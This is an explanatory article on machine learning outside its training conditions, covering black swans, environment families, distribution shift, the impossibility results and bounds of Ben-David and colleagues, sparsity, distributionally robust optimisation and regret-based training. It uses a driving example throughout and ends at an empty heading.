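# Machine learning outside its assumed environments: black swans and the limits of generalisation guarantees

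## Training data, environment families and black swans: the basic ideas

A machine-learning system is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Engineers adjust the program until it does well on the examples, check it on some more, and release it. The examples always come from a limited range of conditions, and people may use the system in different ones. Researchers call the study of this problem out-of-distribution generalisation. They have proved many generalisation guarantees, which are theorems that put an upper limit on a system's error in situations that its training did not include. Each theorem holds only under stated assumptions about those situations. Some very damaging events fall outside everyone's assumptions. People have called such events black swans since 2007, after a book by the former options trader Nassim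 Nicholas Taleb.

### A driving policy from two cities

Suppose a company wants a driving policy, a program that turns camera images into actions. It records human drivers in Phoenix and Los Angeles and trains the policy on the recordings. For simplicity, consider only the policy's repeated decision whether to go or wait. The input X is an image, the label Y is the decision a competent local driver would make, and the policy is a function f from images to decisions.

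Images and answers turn up in the recordings with certain frequencies (a great deal of dry road, very little hail), and these frequencies make up the training distribution. The company keeps some recordings out of the training and uses them afterwards as a test set. Then it sells the car in Boston and London, and this stage, real use, is deployment. The test set comes from the same two cities as everything else. A good score on it is evidence that the policy has done more than memorise its examples, and weak evidence about Boston. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, splits the error in deployment accordingly:

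$$R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + \Delta_{P\to Q}(f)$$

Here P is the training distribution, Q is the deployment distribution, R is the average error under each, and Δ is the increase in average error when moving from P to Q. A test set drawn from P gives an estimate of the average error under P but not of Δ.

An environment is one set of conditions that produces data. In this example it is a city; elsewhere it might be a hospital, a year or a level of a video game. The environment family is the set of environments that a method, a proof or a test assumes the system may meet. Phoenix and Los Angeles are the training environments, and the company might take "American cities in all seasons" as its family. Boston is then in-family and London is out-of-family. Somebody has to decide where the family ends, because the recordings don't determine it, and the training environments are usually a small part of the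 family chosen. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) also assumes in its set-up that the distribution in an unseen environment can be very different from those in training.

### Average error and worst-case error

The expected error of a policy in one environment e is

$$R_e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P_e}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big]$$

The loss ℓ measures how bad an answer is, and the formula averages it over the images and labels that environment e produces. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, R_e(f) is the share of images in that city that the policy gets wrong.

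The worst-case error over a family of environments is

$$\sup_{e\in\mathcal{E}} R_e(f)$$

where "sup", the supremum, is for a finite list just the largest value. It is the policy's average error in whichever city of the family suits it worst. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) takes this quantity as the thing to minimise, with data from only some of the environments in hand.

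Ordinary training instead minimises the error on all the training data pooled together, so each city counts in proportion to its share of the data. Pooled error and worst-case error across cities can rank policies in opposite orders. Suppose 90% of the recordings come from Phoenix and 10% from Los Angeles. Policy A errs on 1% of images in Phoenix and 9% in Los Angeles, while policy B errs on 3% and 4%. A has the lower pooled error (1.8% against 3.1%), but B has the lower worst-case error (4% against 9%).

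Worst-case error also depends on both the policy and the family. If the company adds London to the family, the worst-case error of both policies may jump, though neither policy has changed. Widening the family can also make some error unavoidable. In Los Angeles a driver may generally turn right at a red light after stopping, while in New York City the driver generally has to wait. Suppose images where this difference matters make up 2% of what the cameras record in each city, and look the same in both. On each such image any policy is wrong in one city or the other, so its two error rates add up to at least 2%, and the larger of them is at least 1%. More training data can't lower that minimum, but telling the policy which city it is in does. Zhao describes the general trade-off: a family that is too large includes environments with arbitrary labels, which makes the objective impossible,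 and one that is too narrow may leave out the change that matters in deployment.

Both quantities can miss rare events because R_e is an average. Something that appears in one image in a million can add at most one millionth to the error rate, even if the mistake kills somebody. Engineers can make the loss reflect the harm, but the average may then become very hard to estimate. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) discusses fat-tailed quantities, for which the probability of exceeding x shrinks only about as fast as x to the power −α. When α is 1 or less, the quantity has no finite average. When α is about 1.13, it takes some 10¹⁴ observations to get an average as reliable as that of 30 observations from a bell curve. The paper is about pandemics, and deaths in separate car crashes have much thinner tails. But deaths from a fault shared by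 a million cars might have fat tails if the fault appeared in all of them on the same night.

### Three kinds of shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the distribution a model encounters in use. Researchers classify shifts by which part of the distribution changes.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift (in the inputs) | $P(X)$ | $P(Y \mid X)$ | Boston has snow on the road, and a red light still means wait. |
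| Label shift (in the label frequencies) | $P(Y)$ | $P(X \mid Y)$ | In a crowded centre "wait" is right 60% of the time instead of 30%, though the scenes that call for waiting look as they did before. |
| Concept shift (in the relation between input and label) | $P(Y \mid X)$ | nothing in particular | The right turn at a red light, legal in Los Angeles, is illegal in New York. |

Label shift can change the best prediction for the same image. Suppose a blurry image is equally common among "go" scenes and "wait" scenes. The image is then no evidence for either label, so the best guess depends only on the base rate. The probability of "wait" is 30% in the old city and 60% in the new one, so the best guess changes from "go" to "wait".

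Covariate shift is mild when the new inputs stay within the support of the training distribution, which is the set of inputs to which it gives positive probability, and severe when some fall outside it. If the new city just has more rain than Los Angeles, rainy images are already in the training support, and engineers can give the existing examples more weight. If the new city has snow and the recordings contain none, engineers have no snowy examples to reweight. The assumption that P(Y | X) stays the same implies that a right answer for a snowy image exists, but it does not provide the policy with that answer. The training data may not settle it either, because two policies can give the same output on every training image and different outputs on every snowy one.

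The names in the table are therefore hypotheses about a shift that need checking. Zhao thinks the most common mistake is to name the shift without checking whether the part assumed to be stable is in fact stable.

### Rare, unfamiliar, or both

It is easy to run together three situations that call for different responses.

A mattress falling off a lorry in front of the car in Los Angeles may appear only once in ten million images, but it still belongs to the environment family of American cities. A proof that holds for that family therefore covers it in principle. The engineers lack examples of such events, and more driving will slowly supply them.

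For a system whose guarantee covers only American cities, left-hand traffic in London is out-of-family, even though it is ordinary there. The guarantee does not apply in London, however strong it is in America. Fixing this is routine: somebody notices that London is missing from the list of environments, adds it, and collects data there.

Now suppose that a hostile group works out which pattern of lane markings steers this particular software into the crash barrier, and paints it across a motorway at night. Every car running the software that reaches the pattern drives into the barrier. This event is rare, very harmful and out-of-family, since the family included no such people, and no amount of recording in Phoenix would have produced an example. Of the three situations, only this one is a candidate black swan.

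### What makes an event a black swan

Taleb gives three conditions for a black swan in *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to *The Black Swan*. The event lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility. It has an extreme impact. After it happens, people construct explanations that make it look predictable. The impact need not be bad, and Taleb's examples include the spread of the Internet.

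The condition about hindsight matters in practice because, as Taleb complains, people learn too precisely from such events. After the First World War, the French built the Maginot Line along the route of the previous German invasion, and in the next war the Germans went around it. Similarly, after an attack with false lane markings, the engineers would add false lane markings to their environment family and perhaps feel that they had dealt with the problem.

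Taleb insists that whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the perpetrators, and he calls the search for an "objective Black Swan" the most severe mistake that readers make with his idea. His technical book, *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), gives the example of a turkey's slaughter, which is a black swan for the turkey but a white swan for the butcher. He adds that the 2001 attacks succeeded because they were unexpected, and that aircraft would have had locked, bulletproof cockpit doors if people had taken the risk seriously on 10 September. This is a difficulty for anyone who specifies an environment family when there are opponents, because an opponent can learn which environments the family includes and choose one that it leaves out.

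Many people called the 2020 pandemic a black swan, although it was far from fitting the definition. Taleb called it a "white swan" in a Bloomberg Television interview on 30 March 2020. PanARMENIAN.Net's *Nassim Taleb says Covid-19 pandemic is not a "black swan"* (2020) reported the remark and added that his 2007 book had named globalisation as a reason to expect a virus to spread in this way. According to AKIpress' *Nassim Taleb* (2020), he said in the same interview that the US government should have recognised the danger in January and stopped air travel.

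He had statistical grounds as well. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) gathered data on 72 epidemics since 429 BC, each with more than 1,000 estimated deaths. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean 4.9 million, a gap that points to a few enormous events. Their estimate of the tail corresponds to an α of roughly 0.6, at which the average would be infinite. No disease can kill more people than are alive, so they corrected for that limit and got an average of about 7 million. The estimate is rough because it rests on the 25 or so epidemics above 200,000 deaths. Still, for anyone who knew this record, a pandemic that kills millions was an in-family event. Its date and size remained unpredictable. As Taleb and colleagues put it, some events have stable and well-known properties "yet they do not lend themselves to prediction".

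The economist Jeffrey Frankel uses "black swan" differently from Taleb. In *Black Swans Like COVID-19 are Forecastable*, he accepts the term for the pandemic, the American housing crash of 2007–09 and the attacks of 2001, but classes all three as known unknowns, events that informed analysts knew could happen. He and Taleb largely agree on the facts about the pandemic and differ mostly over the word.

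*Quantifying the Unexpected* (2022) departs further from Taleb and offers an objective test. An event is a black swan if its size exceeds a threshold calculated from the sizes of past events of its kind. For wildfires in Alberta, which have a long record, a fire 1.54 times the size of the largest one observed would qualify. For pandemics, with few on record, the threshold is more than 5 billion deaths. For wars between states and daily movements of the Dow Jones share index, no event of any size could qualify. The test is useful as a measure of how well past data determine a distribution, but planners would have little use for a term that covers only those pandemics that kill most of humanity.

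The observer-dependent definition of a black swan suits machine learning better, because an environment family also depends on someone's assumptions. But we can identify a model's family from its assumptions, while whether an event is a surprise depends on what a person expected. A model of airline bookings fitted to data from 2010 to 2019 did not include a worldwide halt to travel in its family, although its builder may have known that pandemics happen.

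### Four answers and four disputed questions

People who build or rely on learning systems have given four main answers to the problem of conditions outside the environment family. The first is to define the family explicitly and prove an error bound over it, so that the guarantee's scope is clear. The second is to base predictions on causal mechanisms, the processes by which direct causes set a variable's value, choosing those that stay the same when the environment changes. The third is to train on a dataset so large and varied that little remains outside it. The fourth is to concentrate on limiting the damage, on the view that any list will miss some events because some uncertainty cannot be given a well-founded probability. The economist Frank Knight distinguished such uncertainty from measurable risk. An engineer can combine these answers, but each takes time and money that the others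 could use.

Which answer looks best depends a good deal on four questions of fact:

- Do good scores on familiar data, or predictors built on causes, carry over to new domains?
- Can a system tell that it has left familiar conditions?
- When an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment, does it also keep the goal that its designers intended?
- How much can testing establish before deployment?

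## Why no method can be guaranteed everywhere

### Two worlds with the same training data

Suppose the recordings from Phoenix and Los Angeles contain no snow, and that 2% of the images a car takes in Boston show a snow-covered road. Now imagine two worlds, A and B. When an image shows no snow, a competent driver would make the same decision in both worlds, but when it shows snow, the driver would go in one world and wait in the other.

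The recordings are identical in the two worlds, so no training method can work out from them which world the car is in. Whatever policy it produces in A, it would also have produced in B. On each snowy image that policy has to answer "go" or "wait", and its answer is right in one world and wrong in the other. Its error rates in the two worlds therefore add up to at least 2%, and the larger of them is at least 1%. If a share q of deployment lies outside the training support, the same reasoning gives

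$$R_A(f)+R_B(f)\ \ge\ q \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \max\{R_A(f),\,R_B(f)\}\ \ge\ \frac{q}{2}$$

for every policy f with two possible answers. A policy that makes no mistakes elsewhere and tosses a coin on snowy images has an expected error of exactly 1% in both worlds, so the minimum can't be raised.

Zhao proves a version of this for any learner that has only training data. More recordings from Phoenix don't help. Unlabelled photographs of Boston in winter don't help either, because the photographs are the same in both worlds and only the correct labels differ. In the earlier example of turning right at a red light, the company could remove the error by telling the policy which city it was in. Here the company can't supply the missing fact unless it collects labelled images of Boston in the snow.

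World B is implausible because snow does not turn every "go" into "wait", but we know this from our experience of roads and not from the recordings. The argument also works with more plausible worlds. On an icy slope a car needs longer to stop, so in some snowy scenes an engineer from Phoenix would not know the right answer. If these scenes make up a quarter of the snowy images, q falls to 0.5% and the minimum error to 0.25%. Background knowledge can shrink q, and enough of it may make q negligible.

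The same difficulty affects safety tests. *Learning to Test* (Zheng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studies how to check that a system such as a power grid will stay stable when its loads change, given observations from only one safe set of conditions. Two grids can produce identical observations under those conditions but behave differently outside them, and then no test can tell the safe grid from the unsafe one. Zheng and colleagues conclude that testing requires some link between the old conditions and the new ones.

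### A bound with a term that needs new labels

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a guarantee that shows what such a link has to supply. It covers problems with two possible labels and holds for every predictor f in some chosen class H, such as all the policies that one network design can express:

$$R_Q(f)\ \le\ R_P(f)+\tfrac12\,d_{H\Delta H}(P,Q)+\lambda$$

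The first term on the right, R_P(f), is the familiar error under the training distribution.

The middle term measures how different the two sets of inputs look to predictors in H:

$$d_{H\Delta H}(P,Q)=2\sup_{h,h'\in H}\big|\,P[h(X)\ne h'(X)]-Q[h(X)\ne h'(X)]\,\big|$$

Any two policies from H give different answers on some fraction of images in the training cities and some fraction in the new city. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these two fractions across all pairs of policies in H. Engineers can estimate it from unlabelled images because it doesn't depend on labels.

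The last term is the combined error of the best single predictor for both places:

$$\lambda=\min_{h\in H}\big[R_P(h)+R_Q(h)\big]$$

If λ is large, no policy in H does well in both environments, so training in one is a poor way to get a policy for the other.

Suppose f errs on 1% of the training images, the rate at which any two policies disagree changes by at most 4 percentage points between the training images and the new city, and λ is 1%. Then f errs on at most 6% of images in the new city.

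The proof takes three steps. Let h\* be the best joint predictor.

1. In the new city, f can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where f and h\* disagree, so its error is at most the error of h\* there plus their rate of disagreement.
2. By the definition of the divergence, this rate of disagreement is at most the rate in the training cities plus half the divergence.
3. In the training cities, f and h\* can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement there is at most the sum of their errors.

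Adding up gives the error of f in training, half the divergence, and the two errors of h\*, which together are λ.

The problem is that λ includes the error of h\* in the new city, which nobody can calculate without knowing the right answers. A sample of labelled images from Boston would let us estimate λ, but as Ben-David and colleagues point out, anyone with enough of them to do so accurately would not need to adapt a predictor from elsewhere. In their experiment on classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative, they assumed λ was negligible and left it out. That is reasonable for reviews, since "excellent" is praise for both a book and a deep fryer, but the assumption rests on a judgement about language rather than a calculation of λ.

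The snowy images also affect this bound, but which term they affect depends on H. If H contains a perfect policy for world A and a perfect policy for world B, the two policies never disagree in the training cities and disagree on 2% of images in Boston, so half the divergence is at least 2%. If H contains no good policy for world B, the divergence may be small, but λ is then large in world B.

This matters for domain-adversarial training, a popular technique in which engineers train a network to process images so that a second network can't guess which city they came from. The technique reduces the divergence, which engineers can measure, but Zhao warns that it can also increase λ, because the right answer may depend on the city. A policy that has discarded everything that distinguishes Los Angeles from New York can't correctly decide in both cities whether to turn right at a red light.

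The bound can also be too weak to be useful. When the review experiment transferred predictors from books and DVDs to clothing, the estimated distance alone put the bound on error well above one half, which is the error rate of random guessing. More distant kinds of product did give higher errors, so the distance still helped to identify which transfers would go badly.

### Plausible assumptions that are not enough

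Covariate shift, the easier assumption that the same image has the same right answer everywhere, cannot replace the assumption of a small λ. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) showed this in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, where the learner can have any number of labelled examples from the training distribution and unlabelled ones from deployment. A small divergence and a small λ together are enough for the learner to succeed, but covariate shift with only one of them is not.

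Their construction for covariate shift with a small divergence uses a single number between 0 and 1 as the input. Every predictor in H is a threshold, which outputs 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. Closely spaced points along the line are numbered in order. The training data use only the odd points, all labelled 0, and deployment uses only the even points. Any stretch of the line contains almost the same share of the odd points as of the even points, so the divergence is tiny. Covariate shift holds because no point occurs in both sets, so no point has two different labels. But the even points might all be labelled 0 or all be labelled 1. The learner receives the same data in either case, so its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, and at least one of them is 50% or more.

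An example for covariate shift with a small λ places all deployment points in the last 1% of the line, again on even points. The training points cover the whole line, but those in the last 1% are all odd. Training labels are 0 between 0.97 and 0.99 and 1 everywhere else. If the deployment labels are all 1, the predictor that always answers 1 is perfect in deployment and wrong on 2% of the training data. If they are all 0, the predictor that answers 1 below 0.97 and 0 above it is perfect in deployment and wrong on 1% of the training data. A good joint predictor therefore exists in both cases, but the learner cannot tell which of the two it needs.

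The second construction also shows the risk in reweighting, a standard remedy that gives more weight to training examples resembling deployment. Ordinary training picks the cut-off at 0.97, which has 1% error, over the alternative, which has 2%. Reweighting concentrates on the last 1% of the line, where the training labels are 1, and so picks the predictor that always predicts 1. This cuts the deployment error from 100% to 0% if the deployment labels are 1, but raises it from 0% to 100% if they are 0.

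The example of odd and even points is in a sense artificial, since no real quantity changes its meaning between two nearly identical values. Ben-David and colleagues defend it by pointing out that when there are vastly more possible inputs than examples, the same input is unlikely to appear in both samples. Two photographs of the same junction, for instance, differ in thousands of pixels. Assuming that the same image has the same right answer therefore tells us almost nothing about new images unless we also assume that similar images have similar answers, and specify what counts as similar. *Adaptation based on generalized discrepancy* also cites proofs that adaptation can require very large samples even when the training and deployment distributions have the same support.

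These results are related to the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s. The theorems concern error on inputs outside the training set, averaged over every possible way of labelling those inputs. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) gives an example with three unseen inputs and two possible labels, so there are eight ways to label the inputs. Every algorithm gets all three inputs right under one labelling, two right under three, one right under three and none right under one. The average error is therefore one half for every algorithm. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) states that for each distribution on which a classifier does well, there is an "inverse" distribution on which it does badly.

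The average treats all situations as equally likely, an assumption that *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* criticises. Someone who thinks the world is fairly orderly has no reason to accept it. The two-worlds argument does not need this assumption, because it is about the worst case and requires only that both worlds be possible. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) draws the more useful lesson that how well an algorithm generalises depends on how closely its built-in preferences match the problems that actually occur.

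### When only a few features matter

Learning systems usually cope well with small novelties. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) try to explain why in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They imagine a network that learns to tell cats from dogs on photographs whose top-left pixel is always red, and is then given a photograph where that pixel is yellow. Nobody expects this to cause trouble, yet the rule "answer correctly if the pixel is red and incorrectly if it is yellow" fits the training data as well as the intended rule. The Ben-David bound doesn't help, because changing one pixel can make the divergence as large as possible.

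Their explanation relies on sparsity. The intended rule ignores the pixel and the perverse rule uses it, so a learner that prefers rules with few features will avoid the perverse one. The theorem makes this precise. Suppose each input has n features, the true rule f depends on at most k of them, and the learner considers only rules that also depend on at most k. Let A be the set of features that f or the learned rule h uses, which has at most 2k members. Then, up to logarithmic factors, about

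$$m\approx\frac{v+k\log n}{\varepsilon}$$

training examples are enough for the following to hold with high probability. Every such rule h that fits all the examples has an error of at most ε, both on the training distribution and on any other distribution in which the features in A have the same joint distribution as in training. All the other features may change in any way whatever. Here v, a standard measure called the VC dimension, expresses how flexible the rules on k features are. The cost of not knowing in advance which features matter is only k log n, so going from a thousand features to a million merely doubles that part.

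Whether h and f disagree on an input depends only on the features in A, so if those features have the same distribution in both environments, h and f disagree equally often in both.

The match can be inexact, as long as every event involving these features with probability at least ε in deployment had at least r times that probability in training. If r = 0.1, for example, something that makes up 5% of deployment must have made up at least 0.5% of training, and the learner needs roughly ten times as many examples. There is no guarantee if r = 0.

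Training and deployment data must overlap on the features that the learned rule h uses, as well as those that the true function f uses. If the correct answer is x₁ and x₂ was always 0 in training, then the rule "x₁, reversed whenever x₂ is 1" fits every training example. But if x₂ is always 1 in deployment, the rule is always wrong, even though the distribution of x₁ has not changed.

Engineers can check only part of this assumption. They can inspect which features h uses and use unlabelled data to compare their distributions, but they can't do the same for f because they don't know which features the true rule depends on. In the driving example, the theorem covers snow if neither the right answer nor the learned policy depends on it. The theorem doesn't apply in World B, where the right answer does depend on snow. It also doesn't apply in London, where the right answer depends on which side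 of the road people use, a feature that never varied in Phoenix or Los Angeles.

The theorem also takes the list of features as given. Aaronson and colleagues discuss this using a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A thing is "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. Every emerald seen so far fits both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue". Sparsity favours green, because grue depends on the date as well as the stone. But for people whose basic concepts were grue and its counterpart "bleen", green would be the concept that depended on the date. The paper also has a version of the theorem in which the answer depends on a few weighted sums of features instead of a few features, so rotating the coordinates makes no difference. This version handles a common property of neural networks, but not a description of the world in terms of grue, because switching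 to that description is not a rotation.

When no sparse rule is perfect, the error bound becomes (opt + λ)/r + ε, where opt is the lowest achievable training error and λ is the combined error of the best single rule. The bound therefore again includes a term that requires labels from deployment. The paper also gives no algorithm for finding the relevant features.

An experiment with census data illustrates the theorem. The researchers trained a model on 2024 census survey data from California to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to Texas. They varied how many of 711 columns of data the model used. With about 100 columns, its accuracy (balanced between the two income groups) was 87.5% on held-out Californians and 86.8% on Texans. With about 700, it was still 87.6% in California but only 77.3% in Texas, so testing only in California would not have revealed the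 drop. The experiment covered one pair of states and one kind of model, and it compared the columns one at a time, not jointly as the theorem requires. The researchers therefore present the result as an association between sparsity and transfer, not as a check of the theorem.

### Which link to trust

Every positive result here depends on some link between known and unknown conditions. The Ben-David bound relies on a predictor that works in both environments and on inputs that are similar as measured by the predictors in H. The sparsity theorem relies on overlap in the features that matter. Zheng and colleagues assume that a learned summary of the operating conditions keeps the same relation to stability when those conditions shift. They prove that their guarantee weakens gradually if the assumption is only roughly true, which is a considerable advantage because nobody can fully verify it.

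*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the link has to be causal: without causal assumptions, no algorithm can generalise uniformly over all possible changes of environment. This claim seems to need qualifying because of the sparsity theorem.

It does not refer to causes, yet it covers an unlimited range of changes in the irrelevant features. The two-worlds argument shows that some assumption is necessary, and causal structure is one of several candidates.

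Ben-David and colleagues suggest that an expert in the field should be able to say whether a candidate assumption is likely to hold for the task, that it should be possible to state the assumption precisely, and that it should be strong enough to yield a guarantee. They thought very few of the assumptions in use in 2010 met all three requirements. Covariate shift is easy to understand and state but too weak, while a small λ is strong enough but an expert can only guess at it. Zhao describes another option, in which the learner compares unlabelled deployment data with its training data and either returns a predictor with a guarantee or rejects the new data. This makes the guarantee safer but sometimes leaves the user without a predictor, and it still relies on an assumption about which differences matter.

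People who build learning systems therefore disagree about which assumed link between training data and new environments to trust, and what resources to devote to protection in case it fails.

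## First view: state the family and prove a bound over it

One group of researchers wants engineers to state the assumed link as an environment family and prove an error bound for every member. Some assumption is unavoidable, they argue, and stating it lets people check it, which is useful even if the family turns out to be wrong. Suppose the driving company defines its family as "American cities, with at most 1% of images very unlike our recordings." A regulator can then ask where the 1% came from, and an engineer from Boston can object that the long winters there could push the share higher. The cars can also count unusual images and raise an alarm when the share passes 1%.

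Zhao wants theories of deep learning to make their assumptions explicit, and points out that a robustness guarantee may need a threat model (a statement of what an attacker can change) that does not follow from natural distribution shift. For example, a proof that a policy withstands any tiny change to the pixels does not show that the policy will work in a Boston winter.

### The worst distribution within a set distance

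Distributionally robust optimisation takes the family to be all distributions close to the training data:

$$\min_f\ \sup_{Q:\ \mathrm{dist}(Q,\hat P)\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big]$$

Here P̂ gives equal weight to each recorded example, and ε is the radius of a ball of distributions around P̂. The method picks the policy with the lowest worst-case expected loss over the distributions Q in the ball. If the true deployment distribution is in the ball, the policy's expected loss in deployment can't exceed this worst case, which is the largest expected loss over the ball.

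Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit Herbert Scarf with pioneering the idea in 1958, when he studied how much stock a newsvendor should order if only the mean and variance of demand are known. They also relate the idea to Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. Someone who can't defend a single probability distribution may still be able to defend a set of them, and can act on the worst one in the set.

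What the ball contains depends on how we measure distance. A common choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)=\sum_x Q(x)\ln\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

The KL divergence KL(Q‖P) is infinite if Q gives positive probability to anything that has probability zero under P. Suppose P is the distribution of recorded images, of which 1% show rain and none show snow. A KL ball of radius 0.145 around P includes distributions in which 10% of images show rain, but no KL ball of finite radius includes one in which even one image in a billion shows snow.

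The problem is worse for data that never repeat exactly. As *Ambiguity set and learning via Bregman and Wasserstein* (2017) explains, every KL ball around a finite sample excludes all continuous distributions, including the one that produced the sample. In *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) warn that KL balls typically fail as confidence sets for the unknown distribution.

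Some related measures allow unseen images but don't account for how strange they are. The total variation distance, for example, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A radius of 0.01 lets 1% of the probability move anywhere, so moving it to a snowy street counts the same as moving it to a screen of static. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) also finds that, under a divergence of this kind, the set of situations in the worst distribution can differ from the original set by at most one, which is an unrealistic model of a new city, where many situations would be new.

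The Wasserstein-1 distance does take strangeness into account. Kuhn and colleagues picture two distributions as piles of sand. The distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand moved times how far it moves. A ball of radius ε then contains every distribution that can be reached from its centre with at most ε of work.

Now suppose that a share m of the new distribution lies at distance d or more from every training example. All of that probability has to travel at least d, so the cost is at least m·d, and therefore

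$$m\le\frac{\varepsilon}{d}$$

If snowy images lie at distance d = 10 from the nearest recording, a ball of radius ε = 0.1 limits m to 1%, so it includes cities with up to 1% snow. Boston in the earlier example has 2% snow and needs a radius of at least 0.2. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) favours Wasserstein balls for rare yes-or-no events because the resulting decisions still perform well when such events occur.

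The worst case is also easy to bound when the loss grows slowly with distance. If the loss rises by at most L per unit of distance, the expected loss anywhere in the ball is at most the training loss plus L·ε. With L = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.02 above the training loss.

But if harm grows with the square of distance, a share ε/d of situations at distance d contributes (ε/d)·d² = εd to the expected loss. If d can be arbitrarily large, so can this contribution, and the worst-case expected loss is infinite for every ball of positive radius. Engineers then have to assume a cap on the distance or on the damage, and justify that assumption.

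### Environments drawn at random

Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2011), in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*, treated environments as a random sample. In their set-up, the training cities and the next city are all drawn from the same distribution μ over environments, and each city produces its own images. A guarantee then applies to the average error over μ, not to the error in every conceivable city.

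An average over cities can hide a few terrible ones. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) therefore looks for a predictor f with the lowest t for which

$$\Pr_{e\sim\mu}\big[R_e(f)\le t\big]\ \ge\ \alpha$$

With α = 0.9, the error is at most t in nine cities out of ten, with no limit in the tenth. The paper accepts this because no predictor can generalise to arbitrary domains. The company can raise α, but with a sample of 100 cities, its estimate of the error in the worst 1% would rely on about one city.

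Bounds of this kind depend on the number of environments, and extra data from the same environments can't replace new ones. Suppose the engineers settle on a policy f, then draw n cities from μ and measure its error in each. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, gives with 95% confidence

$$\mathbb{E}_{e\sim\mu}[R_e(f)]\ \le\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n R_{e_i}(f)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2n}}$$

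For n = 100, the last term is 0.122, a margin of about 12 percentage points. Another ten million images from each city would make each measured error more accurate but would not reduce this margin.

For example, suppose the policy fails completely in the 2% of cities that have trams. There is a 13% chance that 100 randomly drawn cities include none of these, and then no number of images from the 100 would reveal the fault. Reducing the margin to one percentage point takes about 15,000 cities. With two cities the margin is 87 points, and even that assumes the company drew Phoenix and Los Angeles at random, which it did not. Sharper inequalities give smaller margins when error rates vary little between cities, but those margins still depend on the number of cities.

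This calculation requires the engineers to fix the policy before they see the 100 cities. If they train on the same cities, they have to pay for having chosen the policy to suit them. PAC-Bayes bounds set the price. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2021) applied them to robots in *PAC-Bayes Control*, where an environment might be one arrangement of obstacles. The engineers choose a probability distribution Π₀ over policies in advance, and training turns it into another distribution, Π. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average cost in new environments (on a scale from 0 to 1) exceeds the average cost in the n training environments by at most

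$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\Pi,\Pi_0)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 100 environments and δ = 0.05, the margin is 17 points if training leaves Π equal to Π₀ and 23 points if the divergence between them is 5. So the further training moves Π from Π₀, the more environments are needed for the same margin.

### Generated levels and minimax regret

An agent that acts over many steps partly creates the situations it meets later. For such an agent, an environment is a whole decision process, meaning the rules for how actions change the state and earn rewards. Researchers describe a family of these processes by letting the rules depend on a context, such as the friction of a floor or the map of a maze. The agent trains in some contexts and has to act in others.

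Video games can supply contexts through procedural generation, in which a program turns a random number into a level. The program defines the family exactly, and engineers can draw as many levels from it as they like. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe and colleagues (2019) used a generated platform game called CoinRun to measure how many levels agents needed. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and tested them on new ones. Agents overfitted substantially with fewer than 4,000 levels, and a gap between training and test scores remained even at 16,000. In a follow-up with sixteen generated games, called Procgen, agents needed as many as 10,000 levels in some games to close the gap. These agents were small networks that learned each game from scratch, so the numbers are not estimates of what a current system would need. The experiments do confirm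 that playing the same few levels for millions of frames is a poor substitute for training on more levels.

Drawing levels at random mostly produces typical ones. An alternative is to search the family for hard levels and train on those, but a search for the lowest score soon finds mazes with no exit. Every policy scores zero there, so such mazes give no reason to prefer one policy to another. Minimax-regret training avoids this by comparing the agent with the best that anyone could do in the same level c:

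$$\mathrm{regret}_c(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}V_c(\pi')-V_c(\pi)$$

V is the expected total reward. Regret is zero in a maze without an exit, and large in a maze that the agent fails to solve but another policy could. An agent whose greatest regret over the family is 0.1 scores within 0.1 of the best possible in every level.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis et al., 2020) trains three networks this way. One designs levels, and the other two play them. The designer's reward is the second player's score minus the first's, so it learns to build levels that are solvable but too hard for the first player. If the three networks reach an equilibrium, the first player's policy minimises the greatest regret over all levels the designer can build. But training may not reach an equilibrium, and the second player's score is only a lower bound on the best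 possible score.

Minimax regret also has a weakness when the agent cannot tell levels apart. Suppose a prize worth 1 is behind the left door in one level and the right door in another. Any policy then has a regret of at least 0.5 in one of the two. If the maximum regret over all levels is 0.5, the agent can have a regret of up to 0.5 in every other level without making the objective worse.

### Choosing the radius and the distance

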